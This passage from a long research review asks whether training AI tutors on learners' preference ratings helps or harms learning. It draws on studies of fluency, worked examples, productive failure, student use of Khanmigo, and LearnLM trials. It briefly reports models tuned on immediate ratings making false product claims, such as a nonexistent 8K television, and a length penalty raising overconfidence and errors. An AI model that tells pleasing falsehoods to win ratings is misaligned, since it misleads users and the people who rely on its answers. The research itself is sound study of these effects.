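If raters overvalue fluency, a developer might subtract points for it. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested the equivalent correction for length. They tuned a small Llama model with a penalty for every extra word-piece. The answers got shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and made more errors on open-ended factual questions. Neither side effect occurred when they tuned it without the penalty. Their explanation is that features such as length and confidence go together in the data, so when the penalty discourages one, tuning increases the other.

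In *One Bias After Another*, a correction for length raised one reward model's accuracy from 56.2% to 75.5% when the correct answer was verbose, with no loss when it was concise. The test used a fixed set of answers, so it doesn't show what a language model would write after tuning on the corrected reward. Lamparth and colleagues examined 30 published corrections and found that none reported enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias rather than moved it elsewhere.

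Penalizing fluency could also reward a model for writing obscurely, which would probably help students no more than hard-to-read fonts do.

### Do more fluent answers teach less?

No study has measured ρ across a model's possible answers to the same question. That would require collecting many answers, rating each for fluency, and testing separate groups of students on what they learned. The available evidence comes from comparisons between a few kinds of teaching, and the results are mixed.

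Some of the evidence suggests that ρ is around zero or positive when the answers are all explanations. Fluent lectures taught about as much as halting ones, or slightly more. In *KnowledgeGain* (Soós, Jiang and Wu, 2026), 30 undergraduates read professional science news, the abstracts of the papers it described, and social-media posts about them. They then answered 80% of questions correctly for news, 75% for abstracts and 49% for posts. The news used more accessible language than the abstracts, and students learned at least as much from it. But they also spent nearly twice as long reading it, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of accessible language.

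Soós and colleagues then compared two systems that write science news, and readers preferred one system's articles in 87% of comparisons. Tests before and after reading showed that this system's readers also learned a larger share of what they hadn't known (0.78 compared with 0.72). The difference was barely significant, and the raw gain in correct answers was almost the same for both systems, but readers of the preferred articles at least didn't learn less. Readers rated the two systems' articles about equally clear, so clarity probably doesn't explain either result.

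A less encouraging result comes from *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025), in which AI judges rated AI-written explanations of a strategy highly, but people who read them did no better than people who worked the strategy out for themselves. Short explanations by experts, which focused on the main decision rule, did help learners who started out stronger. These were exploratory comparisons of subgroups, and the AI explanations were long and well structured, which isn't quite the same as fluent. The results suggest that highly rated explanations may add nothing to learning.

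The clearest negative result is the Harvard experiment, in which students felt they learned more from the lecture but scored lower after it. The two classes differed in who first tried to solve the problems. This suggests that ρ could depend heavily on whether the candidate answers all do the same amount of the student's work.

Suppose half of a model's answers about fractions are explanations and half are guiding questions. Within each kind, more fluent answers teach better, with a correlation of 0.3. Explanations are on average 2 SD more fluent than questions but 1 SD worse for learning, using the SDs within each kind. Across all the answers, ρ is then about −0.13, and with the weights used earlier, tuning would still help. If explanations were 2 SD worse for learning, ρ would be −0.35, which is just low enough for tuning to do harm.

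So within each kind of answer, clearer ones can teach more, even if the most fluent answers overall teach less. But training on ratings does harm only if the gap between the two kinds is large and the model writes both. If the starting model almost always explains, its answers differ mainly in how well they explain, and tuning on ratings may improve them. Students would then miss out because the model never starts asking questions, and a comparison with its earlier version would show no decline.

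### Tutors that adapt to what students like

Developers have begun to build tutors that teach each student in the style they prefer. This gives ratings more influence, because the style a student likes determines how they are taught from then on.

*Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) tests a system that chooses among six answer styles, including a rigorous prover, a patient step-by-step coach and a Socratic guide. The system shows a student two answers to each question, records which one they choose and uses earlier students' choices to guess sooner what the next student prefers. The students are language models playing written characters. On new students and topics, the system closed 44 to 48% of the gap between showing random styles and always showing the two the student would like best.

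In *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants*, Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained a tutor that can explain directly or ask questions. Simulated students react to each turn, and the tutor switches style when their replies suggest they want the other one. In lessons where the student's preference changed partway through, 76.7% of student replies contained no complaint. A version that knew the new preference in advance reached 79.2%.

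*Sherpa* (2026) trains a third system to tutor in the way a student asks for. Ninety-six human teachers compared its replies with an ordinary model's in 320 situations built from 80 mathematics conversations. They preferred the *Sherpa* tutor in 79.6% of judgements that weren't ties, and most often said that its guidance better fitted the approach the student had asked for.

None of the three studies measured whether students learned more. Puech and colleagues warn that the style students prefer may not be the one that best helps them learn, and Shen and colleagues say that the satisfaction they simulated isn't evidence of human learning.

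But following preferences wouldn't push every student towards easy explanations. Some of the simulated students wanted to be asked questions, and the adults in Asher and colleagues' study found guiding questions more interesting and less frustrating than explanations. A tutor that adapts to each student would give these students questions, whereas tuning on the average preference might give everybody explanations. The students at risk are those who ask for explanations but would learn more from questions. Researchers could find out how many there are by randomly giving some students the style they didn't choose.

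### Why ratings might matter less than the argument assumes

One objection is that paid raters usually aren't learning from the answers, so they can't mistake ease for their own progress. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that if raters favour agreement partly because they share the user's mistaken belief, the bias towards sycophancy should be stronger when the person who asked the question also rates the answers. By the same reasoning, the illusion of learning may affect a student's thumbs-up more than a paid rater's comparison.

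Nobody seems to have tested this for explanations. A contractor may still prefer a polished explanation because it is pleasant to read or looks like good work. Using contractors removes one reason to overvalue fluency, but contractors may also give less weight to learning, since they can only guess at it.

Developers can also tell raters to judge how well an answer teaches. If such instructions raised the weight on learning in the model from 0.3 to 0.6 and changed nothing else, then at a ρ of −0.5, choosing the best of 16 answers would raise learning by 0.20 SD instead of lowering it by 0.40 SD. Instructions could make a large difference, but only if raters can tell which answer teaches more, and the Harvard students could not make that kind of judgment.

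The broadest objection is that ratings are now only part of training. Lambert notes that the last stages of industry training serve many more goals than the original method did. Developers also train models on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, and on feedback from models that apply written principles. Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for this feedback from models, because it need not copy human annotators' biases.

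Training on checkable tasks limits the damage that ratings can do to correctness, but it doesn't help to choose between two correct answers. A written principle that the model should let students do some of the work can help, but its effect depends on how well an AI judge recognises good teaching. In the study by Soós and colleagues, AI judges' scores for accuracy, completeness, relevance and clarity correlated only weakly with what people learned from an article.

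Companies don't publish enough about these signals to show how much ratings still affect the way a model explains fractions. The weights of 0.3 and 1 could be far from those in any current system, and a principle that favours teaching could outweigh both.

### The missing experiment

A direct test would train one model on ratings and another on measured learning, then test people who had studied with each. No such study appears to exist. The closest study is Liang, Hu and colleagues' *RLHS* (2025), which makes the equivalent comparison for shopping advice.

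Liang and colleagues trained two copies of a small Llama model on a larger language model's judgements of conversations about purchases. For one copy, the larger model judged each conversation straight after it ended. For the other, it first saw a simulation of how the purchase turned out. The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop for items that had to meet a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. Each person could ask one of the two trained copies about the products before deciding whether to buy.

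| What people did or reported | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained on judgements after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the advice (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

The value of a decision was −1 for an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product. People were about equally satisfied with both models at first, so a developer who checked only immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the one that led to much better decisions.

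This is good evidence that training on first impressions can produce a worse outcome than training on later ones. But the harm came from the first model's false claims, such as that a television had 8K resolution when it didn't, whereas a fluent explanation of fractions can be entirely true. Shoppers also learned within minutes whether they had bought the wrong thing, while a student may never connect a poor test result with an explanation they read a week before.

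An equivalent study of learning would randomly assign students to the two models and test them without the model's help at least a week later. It would also need a third group using the model from before either kind of training. Without that group, lower scores among students who used the rating-trained model could mean that training on ratings made its teaching worse, or that it improved the teaching less than the other training did.

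## When is a direct, easy answer the better one?

The polished explanation helps some people more than the question about quarter-pizzas does. A student who has never seen a fraction divided may not know how to answer the question, and a student who ignores it will learn nothing from it. A cook who needs 6 cups of flour and has only a 2/3-cup measure just wants to know how many times to fill it. Raters who prefer the direct answer for these people are right, and tuning on their choices makes the model more useful.

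### Beginners learn from seeing the steps

Students who study worked examples, which are problems with the full solution written out, as well as solving practice problems often solve later problems more efficiently and pay more attention to how the problems are structured. Students who get only practice problems tend to resort to trial and error. *Learning from Examples* (Atkinson, Derry and colleagues, 2000) describes how John Sweller and others showed this in the 1980s, overturning mathematics teachers' long-held assumption that students learn to solve problems by solving a lot of them.

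The usual explanation is that people can hold only a few new things in mind at once. A beginner who has to search for the next step has little attention left to notice why it works, and a worked example supplies that step. An advanced student already knows the steps, so a full explanation only adds text to check against what they know. *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction* (Kalyuga, 2007) reviews experiments in which the same help was good for beginners but useless or harmful for more advanced learners. Four of the experiments compared worked examples with solving problems or exploring. A positive number means the examples taught more.

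| Task | Learners | Effect for beginners | Effect for advanced learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming relay circuits | 24, before and after training | +0.90 SD | +0.23 SD |
| Writing equations for relay circuits | 17, before and after training | +0.69 SD | −0.33 SD |
| Using a database program | 17 beginners, 15 advanced | +0.91 SD | −0.31 SD |
| Coordinate geometry | 21 beginners, 21 advanced | +1.20 SD | −0.36 SD |

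These groups are too small to show reliably that examples harm advanced learners. A 2025 meta-analysis by Tetzlaff and colleagues, summarised in Learning & the Brain's *One Size Doesn’t Fit All*, provides better evidence of a reversal. Across 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants, beginners learned about 0.51 SD more with a lot of support than with little, while advanced learners learned 0.43 SD more with little. The pattern was strongest at university and weaker in languages and the humanities, and few of the studies covered primary schools.

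Ease was sometimes a good guide to learning in this research. In one experiment Kalyuga describes, trainees studied electrical wiring diagrams with or without written explanations embedded in them. Beginners learned much more with the explanations. After extensive training, trainees learned more from the diagram alone and also rated it easier, so choosing the easier version at that stage would have helped them learn.

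Examples can also fail to teach if they are hard to follow. Atkinson and colleagues describe geometry lessons in which students had to match a written solution to a separate diagram. These examples worked no better than ordinary practice until the researchers moved the text into the diagram. Like reading a bad font, matching the two took extra effort that didn't help students learn.

The best wording of an explanation also depends on the reader. Kalyuga cites a 1996 study by McNamara and colleagues, who added explanations to a science text to connect its ideas more clearly. Readers who knew little about the subject learned more from the fuller text. Those who knew a lot did better on inference questions after reading the sparse text, although both groups remembered more of what the fuller text stated. So for the same set of answers, fluency could correlate positively with learning for a beginner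 and negatively for an advanced student.

This creates a problem with paid raters that is separate from the illusion of learning. A contractor who learned fractions years ago is an advanced reader and may be bored by steps that a beginner needs. If so, contractors' choices would push a model towards explanations that are too brief for beginners. This is an inference, since these experiments didn't involve rating AI answers. Some reward models are also biased towards long answers, which would counteract the push towards brevity.

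### Trying first, then getting the explanation

Research on what Manu Kapur calls productive failure seems to point the other way. *Productive Failure* (Kapur and Roll, 2023) uses the example of teaching standard deviation. In direct instruction, the teacher explains the concept and the formula before students use them to solve problems. In productive failure, students first try to solve a problem that needs the concept, usually without success, and the teacher then explains the concept.

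In Kapur's (2012) *Productive failure in learning the concept of variance*, students who tried first understood the concept better, were better at transferring it to new problems, and were no worse at the routine procedure. *Productive Failure in Learning Math* reports the same pattern in two randomised studies.

The two lines of research conflict less than they seem to. Kapur's students all got a direct explanation in the end, so the studies show when to explain and give no reason to withhold the explanation. Attempting the problem first improved understanding and transfer, but both orders taught the procedure well. Students who have never heard of standard deviation can still try sensible ways to measure how spread out a set of numbers is, whereas a student with no ideas to try is stuck. With young children, teaching the concept first can work better.

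Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven, who study tutoring software, call the choice between giving and withholding help the assistance dilemma. They want researchers to work out how much help is best, given the goal and what the student already knows. *Assistance dilemma*, a page by the research centre LearnLab, quotes their view that the dilemma won't be resolved "by determining which side is right".

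For example, a student might have to find how many jugs of water, each holding 2/3 of a litre, will bring a tank from 4 litres to 10. The equation is (2/3)x + 4 = 10. The three approaches would suggest roughly the following.

| Approach | Student new to equations | Student who solves them routinely |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | Show every step: subtract 4, then divide 6 by 2/3 to get 9. Then set a similar problem | Set the problem without an explanation |
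| Productive failure | Let the student try drawing or counting jugs, then teach the equation | Set a problem that needs a new idea, such as two tanks filling at different rates |
| Assistance dilemma | Show more steps if the aim is to master the procedure, and ask more if the aim is to understand it. Adjust to the replies | Wait, and give a hint if the student gets stuck |

They largely agree about the advanced student. For the beginner, the choice depends on whether the student has any idea what to try and on what the lesson is for. An assistant that sees only "how do I solve (2/3)x + 4 = 10?" has neither piece of information, and a rater comparing two answers usually doesn't either.

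The research on beginners is mainly an argument against leaving them without support, and a good guiding question can be a form of support. The beginners in Asher and colleagues' study learned more from guiding questions than from explanations, but their tutor led them through each problem in small steps, which is far more help than Sweller's students had when they practised alone.

### Questions that students don't answer

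A guiding question can teach only the students who try to answer it. Participants in a short experiment usually try, but a student at home can ignore the question or open another chatbot.

In *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did*, Kobler, Clemson and colleagues (2026) studied how students use AI outside experiments. They analysed 500 conversations, containing 12,650 messages, from university science and computing courses. Four hundred came from optional tools that teachers had designed to support learning, mostly by asking questions and giving hints. The other hundred came from a course that encouraged students to use an unrestricted assistant for all their work. A language model classified the messages, and its judgements correlated fairly well with those of human raters.

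Students were mainly looking for answers in 66.5% of conversations with the teachers' tools and 92% of those with the unrestricted assistant. Only 15.5% and 2%, respectively, were mainly exploratory. The paper also reports that when an AI offered guidance, 49.0% of students ignored it, 20.8% rephrased their question to get round it and 18.3% asked outright for the answer.

Those three percentages probably describe how students resisted when they did resist. If they covered all replies, almost nobody would have accepted guidance, which can't be right. The researchers also gave each conversation a resistance score, counting a refusal as 1 and a sidestep as 0.5, and the average was only about 0.22. If 88% of replies had been refusals or sidesteps, it would have been above 0.5. Students still left a lot of questions unanswered, since a score of 0.22 could mean that they refused 22% of the time,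 sidestepped 44% of the time, or did some of each.

Students seem to have resisted stricter questioning more. One biochemistry course used two of the tools in turn. The first asked questions but gave answers when students pressed for them, and its resistance score was 0.16. The second held back answers until students showed understanding, and its score was 0.33. Its conversations were also longer (14.5 messages on average, compared with 9.0), so students didn't simply give up on it. Students used the second tool later in the semester, when exams were closer, which may explain part of the difference.

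Looking for an answer isn't necessarily a bad way to study. The tool with the least exploratory conversations was for practising past exam questions, and students used it as intended. Kobler and colleagues didn't test what students learned.

Kobler and colleagues also checked whether satisfaction is related to this kind of behaviour, using 100 conversations from another dataset in which students on Korean university writing courses had rated ChatGPT's responses. None of four measures was significantly correlated with satisfaction (correlations ranged from −0.11 to 0.08). They conclude that satisfaction is unrelated to how well a conversation serves teaching goals. But the measures mostly describe what the students did, such as whether they explored a topic or resisted hints, rather than how well ChatGPT taught. A sample of 100 could also miss a correlation of up to about 0.2 in either direction.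 The result suggests that ratings are uninformative about how students study with an assistant, but not that they are misleading.

### Two years with a tutor that withholds answers

Khanmigo, an AI tutor on the practice website Khan Academy, gives hints and questions instead of answers. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) tested Khan Academy with Khanmigo in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. They randomly assigned one or two of the three grades in each school to use both in daily remedial mathematics sessions. The other grades kept their usual sessions, which often included other practice software.

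Message records from the second year cover 563 students, and 96% of them wrote to the tutor, Khanmigo, at least once. But the median student did so on only a third of the days they practised, and in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake.

| What students sent Khanmigo | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| A bare answer to one of its questions | 39.4% |
| A click on a suggested prompt | 24.2% |
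| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| Little effort, such as "idk" or a request for the answer | 12.6% |
| Something unrelated to mathematics | 9.3% |

The bare answers are hard to interpret because a short reply is often an appropriate response to a guiding question. Students also rarely wrote after making a mistake, which is clearer evidence that they weren't seeking help. Partway through the second year, Khan Academy made the chat window open automatically, but students wrote no more often than before, so the extra click probably wasn't the reason they wrote so rarely.

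The programme raised mathematics scores by 0.02 SD in the first year, which is indistinguishable from zero, and by 0.08 SD in the second. The average over both years was 0.06 SD per school year, just above a small effect on Kraft's scale. The programme cost about $15 per student per year. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Sal Khan, who founded Khan Academy, prefers a figure of 0.14 SD, the estimated effect of a full second year in the sessions. That estimate assumes that the programme had no further effect on students after they left the sessions, and many left as their scores improved.

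Khanmigo may have contributed little. The gains were about what Khan Academy practice produces without an AI tutor. Students in the programme who mastered more skills improved more, but among students who mastered similar numbers of skills, those who chatted more with Khanmigo did not. However, Oreopoulos and Low can't isolate Khanmigo's effect because no group had Khan Academy without it.

Like Khanmigo, another AI tutoring programme had low use. LA School Report says it expected two 30-minute sessions a week, but students averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in another. Getting students to use a tutor more may not be enough to help them learn. Oreopoulos and Low cite an experiment in which human tutors got students to use a reading platform more, but the students' reading didn't improve.

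A direct explanation can teach more on average than a guiding question if many students don't try to answer the question. Suppose an explanation adds 4 points to a student's test score and 90% of students read it, while a guiding question adds 6 points but only for students who try to answer it. The explanation adds 3.6 points on average, so the question is better only if more than 60% of students try. A study in which every student read the explanation or tried the question would put the question 2 points ahead, because it wouldn't account for students who do neither.

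We can't put real numbers into that sum, because neither the Khanmigo trial nor Kobler and colleagues' study randomly assigned some students to a tutor that explained directly. Students might have ignored its explanations just as often. Students in the course with the unrestricted assistant used it more steadily through the semester, but mostly to get answers, and the Turkish students who copied solutions from GPT-4 learned less. The case for direct answers is strongest when a student reads an explanation in order to do the next problem alone, and weakest when the AI does the homework for them.

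### What the person asked for

Many people who ask an assistant a question, like the cook with the 2/3-cup measure, aren't trying to learn. Even students often want an answer. In *Students' Epistemological Beliefs and their Chatbot Preferences in AI-mediated Physics Learning*, Sirnoorkar and Mamidpalliwar (2026) surveyed 1,191 students in a large American physics course who were about to study waves with a chatbot. Of these students, 52% wanted it to guide them at first and give the answer if they stayed stuck, 39.6% wanted direct answers, and only 7.6% wanted guidance alone.

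The students answered the survey before they began the activity, and they earned extra credit just for taking part. If they had faced a deadline that night, more of them might have chosen direct answers. The survey didn't measure which kind of chatbot taught them more. Students who chose the combination had more sophisticated beliefs about how people learn physics than those who wanted answers, but the difference was tiny and disappeared under a stricter statistical test.

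People disagree about what an assistant should do when a request conflicts with a longer-term goal. Suppose a student on a mathematics course asks at midnight for the answer to the tank problem. The simplest policy is to give it. The student knows things the assistant doesn't, such as whether they have already done ten similar problems or have a history essay due in the morning. Kobler and colleagues accept that looking for answers may be a reasonable response to such pressures. They also warn against using their findings to take AI away from students, some of whom rely on it because of a disability or a language barrier. On this view, withholding the answer for the student's own good is paternalistic, because it replaces the student's judgement with the assistant's.

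The usual reply is that the student wants to go to bed now but enrolled to learn mathematics, so helping them learn serves a goal they chose. Oreopoulos and Low suggest that students avoid a tutor partly because the effort comes now and the benefit comes later, and a student may regret that choice by the time of the exam. If a student wrongly believes that reading the answer will teach them just as much, correcting that belief is also different from overruling their wishes.

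That reply works well when the goal is explicit. A school can decide that a tutor for 12-year-olds won't give answers, just as it already decides which exercises they do. The reply works less well for an adult who has told a general assistant nothing about their aims. The argument from false beliefs also depends on evidence that people hold them, and some learners, such as the Middlebury students who had used AI, judged its benefit quite accurately. Even where people are mistaken, an assistant could correct them without withholding anything, by telling them that they may remember more if they try the problem first.

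An assistant could also ask whether the student wants the answer or help in finding it. This respects the student's choice, but it adds a step for everyone, including the cook, and a tired student will probably ask for the answer. The same student might choose differently at the start of a course than at midnight, and the assistant would then have to decide which choice to follow. The option that most of the physics students picked avoids some of this difficulty, because it starts with guidance and lets the student end it.

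When the goal is unclear, an assistant can answer directly and then offer a similar problem to try. The cook can easily ignore the problem, and a student who tries it gets an example followed by practice, which Atkinson and colleagues recommend for beginners. But the student loses the benefit of trying a problem before seeing the answer, so this approach works better for learning a procedure than for learning a new concept. Raters might still mark the answer down, because someone like a contractor who can already divide fractions doesn't need the extra problem.

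## Can teachers' judgement replace learners' ratings?

A developer who distrusts learners' ratings can have teachers compare the answers instead, or have raters mark each answer against written criteria, and keep the rest of preference training the same. Typical criteria are whether the tutor finds the student's mistake, holds back the solution, asks a useful question and replies at the right level for the student.

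Suppose the student has written that 3 ÷ 1/4 is 3/4. The polished explanation of dividing by a fraction is correct, but it reveals the method without mentioning the mistake. The question about quarter-pizzas helps the student notice the mistake, because even one pizza contains four quarters. A teacher using these criteria would probably choose the question, even if most students would rather read the explanation.

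### Training a model on standards for teaching

The most developed example is LearnLM, a version of Google's Gemini tuned for teaching. *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education* (2024) describes Google's first attempt, which used no ratings. The team collected chats between paid tutors and learners, generated others by having AI models play both parts, and worked with teachers to write a small number of exemplary conversations. They then trained a model to imitate examples like these. They thought reinforcement learning was more promising but had no good measure of successful teaching to use as a reward.

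Later that year the team stopped looking for a single measure because, as they explain in *LearnLM* (2024), the ideal tutor is too hard to define. Behaviour that suits one class may be wrong for another. They leave the definition to the teacher or developer, who writes instructions such as "do not give away the answer". Raters read conversations that begin with such instructions and judge how well each reply follows them. The team uses these judgements to train a reward model, as in ordinary preference training, and found this much more effective than imitation. They also mix the teaching data with Gemini's usual training data, so the model can tutor when instructed to and otherwise behave like a normal assistant.

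The reward therefore measures how well the model carries out a teacher's plan. If the teacher asks for guiding questions in a class that needs worked examples, a model with a perfect score will teach that class badly.

Petukhova, Nguyen and Kochmar (2026), in *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation*, built a definition of good teaching into the data instead. GPT-5 wrote a tutor's reply to each of 5,878 incorrect solutions to mathematics problems. GPT-4.1 then wrote five worse versions of each reply, each with a different flaw: a factual error, missing the mistake, missing the misconception behind it, revealing the final answer or confusing wording. The researchers paired each original reply with its worse versions and used the resulting 29,390 pairs to tune small models with DPO. They read the "confusing" replies and found that many were harmless paraphrases,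 so they gave those pairs half the weight of the rest.

In a small comparison, people preferred the best tuned model's replies to those of GPT-5 in 54.3% of cases, and their most common complaint about GPT-5 was that it revealed the answer. But even after the researchers had added 20,000 pairs to stop the tuned model copying wrong numbers, about 30% of its replies failed a check for factual errors, compared with 4% of GPT-5's.

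An older method relied on a single model's judgement. Sonkar, Ni and colleagues (2024), in *Pedagogical Alignment of Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 and a smaller tutor reply to the same simulated student. Whenever the two assessed the student differently or chose different next steps, the researchers recorded GPT-4's reply as better. After training, a Llama model matched GPT-4's assessments and choices 77% of the time, up from 64%. A closer match improves teaching only if GPT-4's choices were good. Other developers combine criteria for good teaching with a prediction of whether the student will solve the problem.

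### Judging as a student and judging as a teacher

A teacher's judgement of an AI tutor can depend on the role they are asked to take. For *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* (2025), Google had 189 educators play students in 49 scenarios, talking to two unnamed AI tutors in turn. A pool of 206 educators and teaching experts then read the conversations, scored each tutor on 25 items and chose the better one.

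Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT-4o tied when the people playing students said which tutor had better helped them reach their learning goal. People who read the same conversations judged Gemini the better tutor in 61% of the comparisons that weren't ties. One educator said of ChatGPT-4o, "As a lazy student, I'd have loved it", but thought it was a poor tutor. The earlier evaluation in *LearnLM* found a similar split. People playing students had no clear preference between LearnLM and the Gemini model it was built from, while readers moderately preferred LearnLM.

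Google's team concludes that what students find immediately helpful often differs from good teaching. Slow replies could also explain the newer result. The people playing students often complained that Gemini was slow, sometimes taking several minutes to reply, while someone reading a finished conversation doesn't have to wait.

Both groups were experts, so expertise alone can't explain the difference. Chen and colleagues' study of university instructors suggests that a developer who hires teachers but asks them which answer they would rather receive may lose much of the benefit.

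### How far do teachers agree?

In *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors*, Pal Chowdhury, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 35 people to compare human and AI tutors without telling them that any of the tutors were AI. The raters said they had teaching experience, but nobody verified this. Five raters judged each of 210 pairs of conversations about school mathematics problems. An AI model played the student in every conversation, and the raters saw only the first five turns.

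On average, the raters preferred the AI tutor for conciseness, empathy and scaffolding, which means helping a student reach the answer without revealing it. Its lead in engagement was not significant. But the raters often disagreed with one another. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.11 for conciseness, 0.17 for scaffolding, 0.22 for engagement and 0.25 for empathy. If two people would agree half the time by chance, the 73% agreement among Ouyang and colleagues' contractors would be about 0.46 on this scale.

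Averaging several raters helps. If kappa is roughly the reliability of one rater, then the reliability of an average of n raters is

n × κ ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × κ]

With a kappa of 0.17, averaging five raters' judgements gives a reliability of about 0.5, and reaching 0.8 takes about 20 raters. A reward model also pools judgements of many different answers, so disagreement makes expert data more expensive but not useless. However, averaging removes only errors that differ between raters. If most teachers overvalue the same thing, a reward model trained on their judgements will also score it too highly, even if more teachers are hired.

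The marks may also reflect a general impression more than separate qualities. One rater's marks for different qualities agreed more closely than different raters' marks for the same quality. The human tutors had labelled the purpose of each message they wrote, and those who labelled more messages as scaffolding generally got worse marks for scaffolding. Pal Chowdhury and colleagues couldn't explain this. The tutors may have guided students badly, or the raters may not have recognised the guidance.

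### Do expert scores predict learning?

Google's team says in *LearnLM* that it is unclear how well scores on its criteria translate into learning. Petukhova and colleagues didn't test learning either, and they note that most current research on AI tutors evaluates the tutors' replies rather than what students learn.

Schools have more experience of scoring teachers by observation. In the Measures of Effective Teaching project, funded by the Gates Foundation, trained observers scored videos of lessons in American schools, and researchers compared the scores with pupils' gains on tests. Pupils of higher-scoring teachers tended to gain more, but the link was modest. One observer's score for a single lesson was unreliable, so the project favoured averaging scores across several lessons and observers. Pupils' answers to specific questions about their classes predicted gains at least as well as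 the observers' scores.

Even a modest correlation between expert scores and learning could be useful for training. If it were 0.2 across the answers a model might give, choosing the highest-scored of 16 answers would raise learning by 0.35 SD of the answers' teaching value (1.77 × 0.2). In the earlier example with invented weights, choosing by learners' ratings lowered learning by 0.40 SD when fluent answers taught much less, but raised it by 0.51 SD when fluency and learning were unrelated. Expert scores would be the better choice only in the first case. Developers therefore need to know how well both kinds of judgement predict learning from the same answers, which they can't find out from classroom observation.

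### Can an AI judge stand in for a teacher?

Teachers' time is expensive, so developers often use another model as the judge. When Pal Chowdhury and colleagues gave their 210 pairs to GPT-4o, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, all three overwhelmingly preferred the AI tutor on every quality. The human raters also leaned towards it, but the AI judges' scores for individual pairs correlated only weakly with theirs. A developer who compared only the overall winners would miss this disagreement with teachers, which matters because preference training learns from individual pairs.

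Petukhova and colleagues used two AI judges, GPT-5 and LoMTL, a small model trained to assess tutoring. GPT-5 rated 76% of its own factually correct replies as clearly giving the student something to do next, but LoMTL gave only 20% of them that rating. The researchers found that GPT-5's replies often contained the full solution, which left the student little to do. LoMTL overrated an older Socratic tutor, giving 92% of its replies the same top rating even though its questions often had nothing to do with the student's error. A tutor could therefore get LoMTL's top rating for asking the student who wrote 3/4 "What should we do next?"

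When the two judges' scores were used to choose between replies, agreement with human raters was 0.44 for GPT-5 and 0.52 for LoMTL, measured by a version of kappa for pairs of raters. LoMTL came close to the level of agreement among the human raters, which was 0.55. But that 0.55 is based on only 15 comparisons, and the raters were students and professors of language technology, not teachers.

Petukhova and colleagues also cite less encouraging results. On one set of tutoring replies, scores from an AI judge called Prometheus 2 were often negatively correlated with human labels. In a 2025 competition to predict human labels for four teaching qualities, the best systems scored between about 0.58 and 0.72 out of 1. Newer judges may do better, but matching people's labels still wouldn't show that they can predict learning. The AI judges in Soós and colleagues' study predicted learning only weakly.

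### LearnLM in UK classrooms

Google and Eedi, a company that runs a mathematics practice platform, tested LearnLM with 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five UK schools (*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, 2025). Students who got the first question in a unit wrong received help and then tried it again. The researchers randomly assigned 91 students to receive prewritten hints and 74 to receive tutoring by text chat. For each chat, the platform chose at random between a human tutor working alone and LearnLM with a human tutor checking every message. All 17 tutors were qualified teachers, and students couldn't see which kind of chat they were in.

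| Correct answers after help | Written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with a tutor checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Any later question in the unit, including the second try | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| First question of the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The last row comes closest to measuring transfer, because students faced a new topic that built on the previous one. LearnLM's lead over human tutors was 5.5 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from −1.4 to +12.4. The researchers put the probability that LearnLM was better than the tutors at 93.6%, and they are nearly certain that it was better than the hints. Students could start the next unit right after the tutored one, so the result doesn't show what they remembered later.

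No student used LearnLM alone. The tutors approved 74.4% of its 3,617 draft messages unchanged, and edited or rewrote the other 926. Of those changes, 44.3% adjusted the pace to avoid exasperating students. One tutor described LearnLM prompting students to explain an answer they already had when they just wanted to move on. Without the tutors' changes, some students might have given up, which could have erased LearnLM's lead.

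The trial therefore compared human tutoring with an AI's suggestions and human tutoring without them. The same tutors worked in both kinds of session, and some said they had learned new ways of questioning from the drafts. If they used these when working alone, the trial would have underestimated how much LearnLM helped.

The trial also can't show whether training on expert judgements made a difference. LearnLM's prompt included instructions to ask Socratic questions and an explanation of the misconception behind each wrong answer. Ordinary Gemini might have done equally well with the same prompt and the same tutors, but no group used it. Google has compared LearnLM with the model it was built from, but only by asking experts which they preferred.

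A newer trial had no tutors checking each message. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports on 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes in Sierra Leone. Half the classes used Gemini's Guided Learning feature in some lessons for about eight weeks. Teachers planned and led the lessons, and students worked with Gemini in pairs. Guided Learning mostly asked questions, and only 2.1% of its messages gave direct solutions.

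These classes scored 0.26 SD higher (95% interval 0.03 to 0.49) on a test that an outside organisation wrote and administered. That is a large effect by Kraft's standards, although Contractor and Reyes note that the analysis covered only 1,423 of the students. Students who were already good at mathematics gained more. The other classes had ordinary lessons without Gemini, so the trial shows that the whole package of Gemini, devices, pair work and lesson plans worked. It doesn't show how much of the gain came from Gemini's training, or whether a version that explained more would have taught less.

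The trials planned so far may not settle this question. A trial in India, listed in the AEA RCT Registry, also compares Guided Learning with regular teaching. Eedi has announced another UK trial that will measure longer-term gains, which would at least provide the missing delayed test.

### Errors that teachers may share with learners

Teachers know the common mistakes in their subject, and they have less reason than students to like a tutor that does the homework. Both facts help explain why the readers in Google's evaluations criticised tutors for giving answers away. But a teacher reading a conversation, like the student, can't see how well the student will do on a later test.

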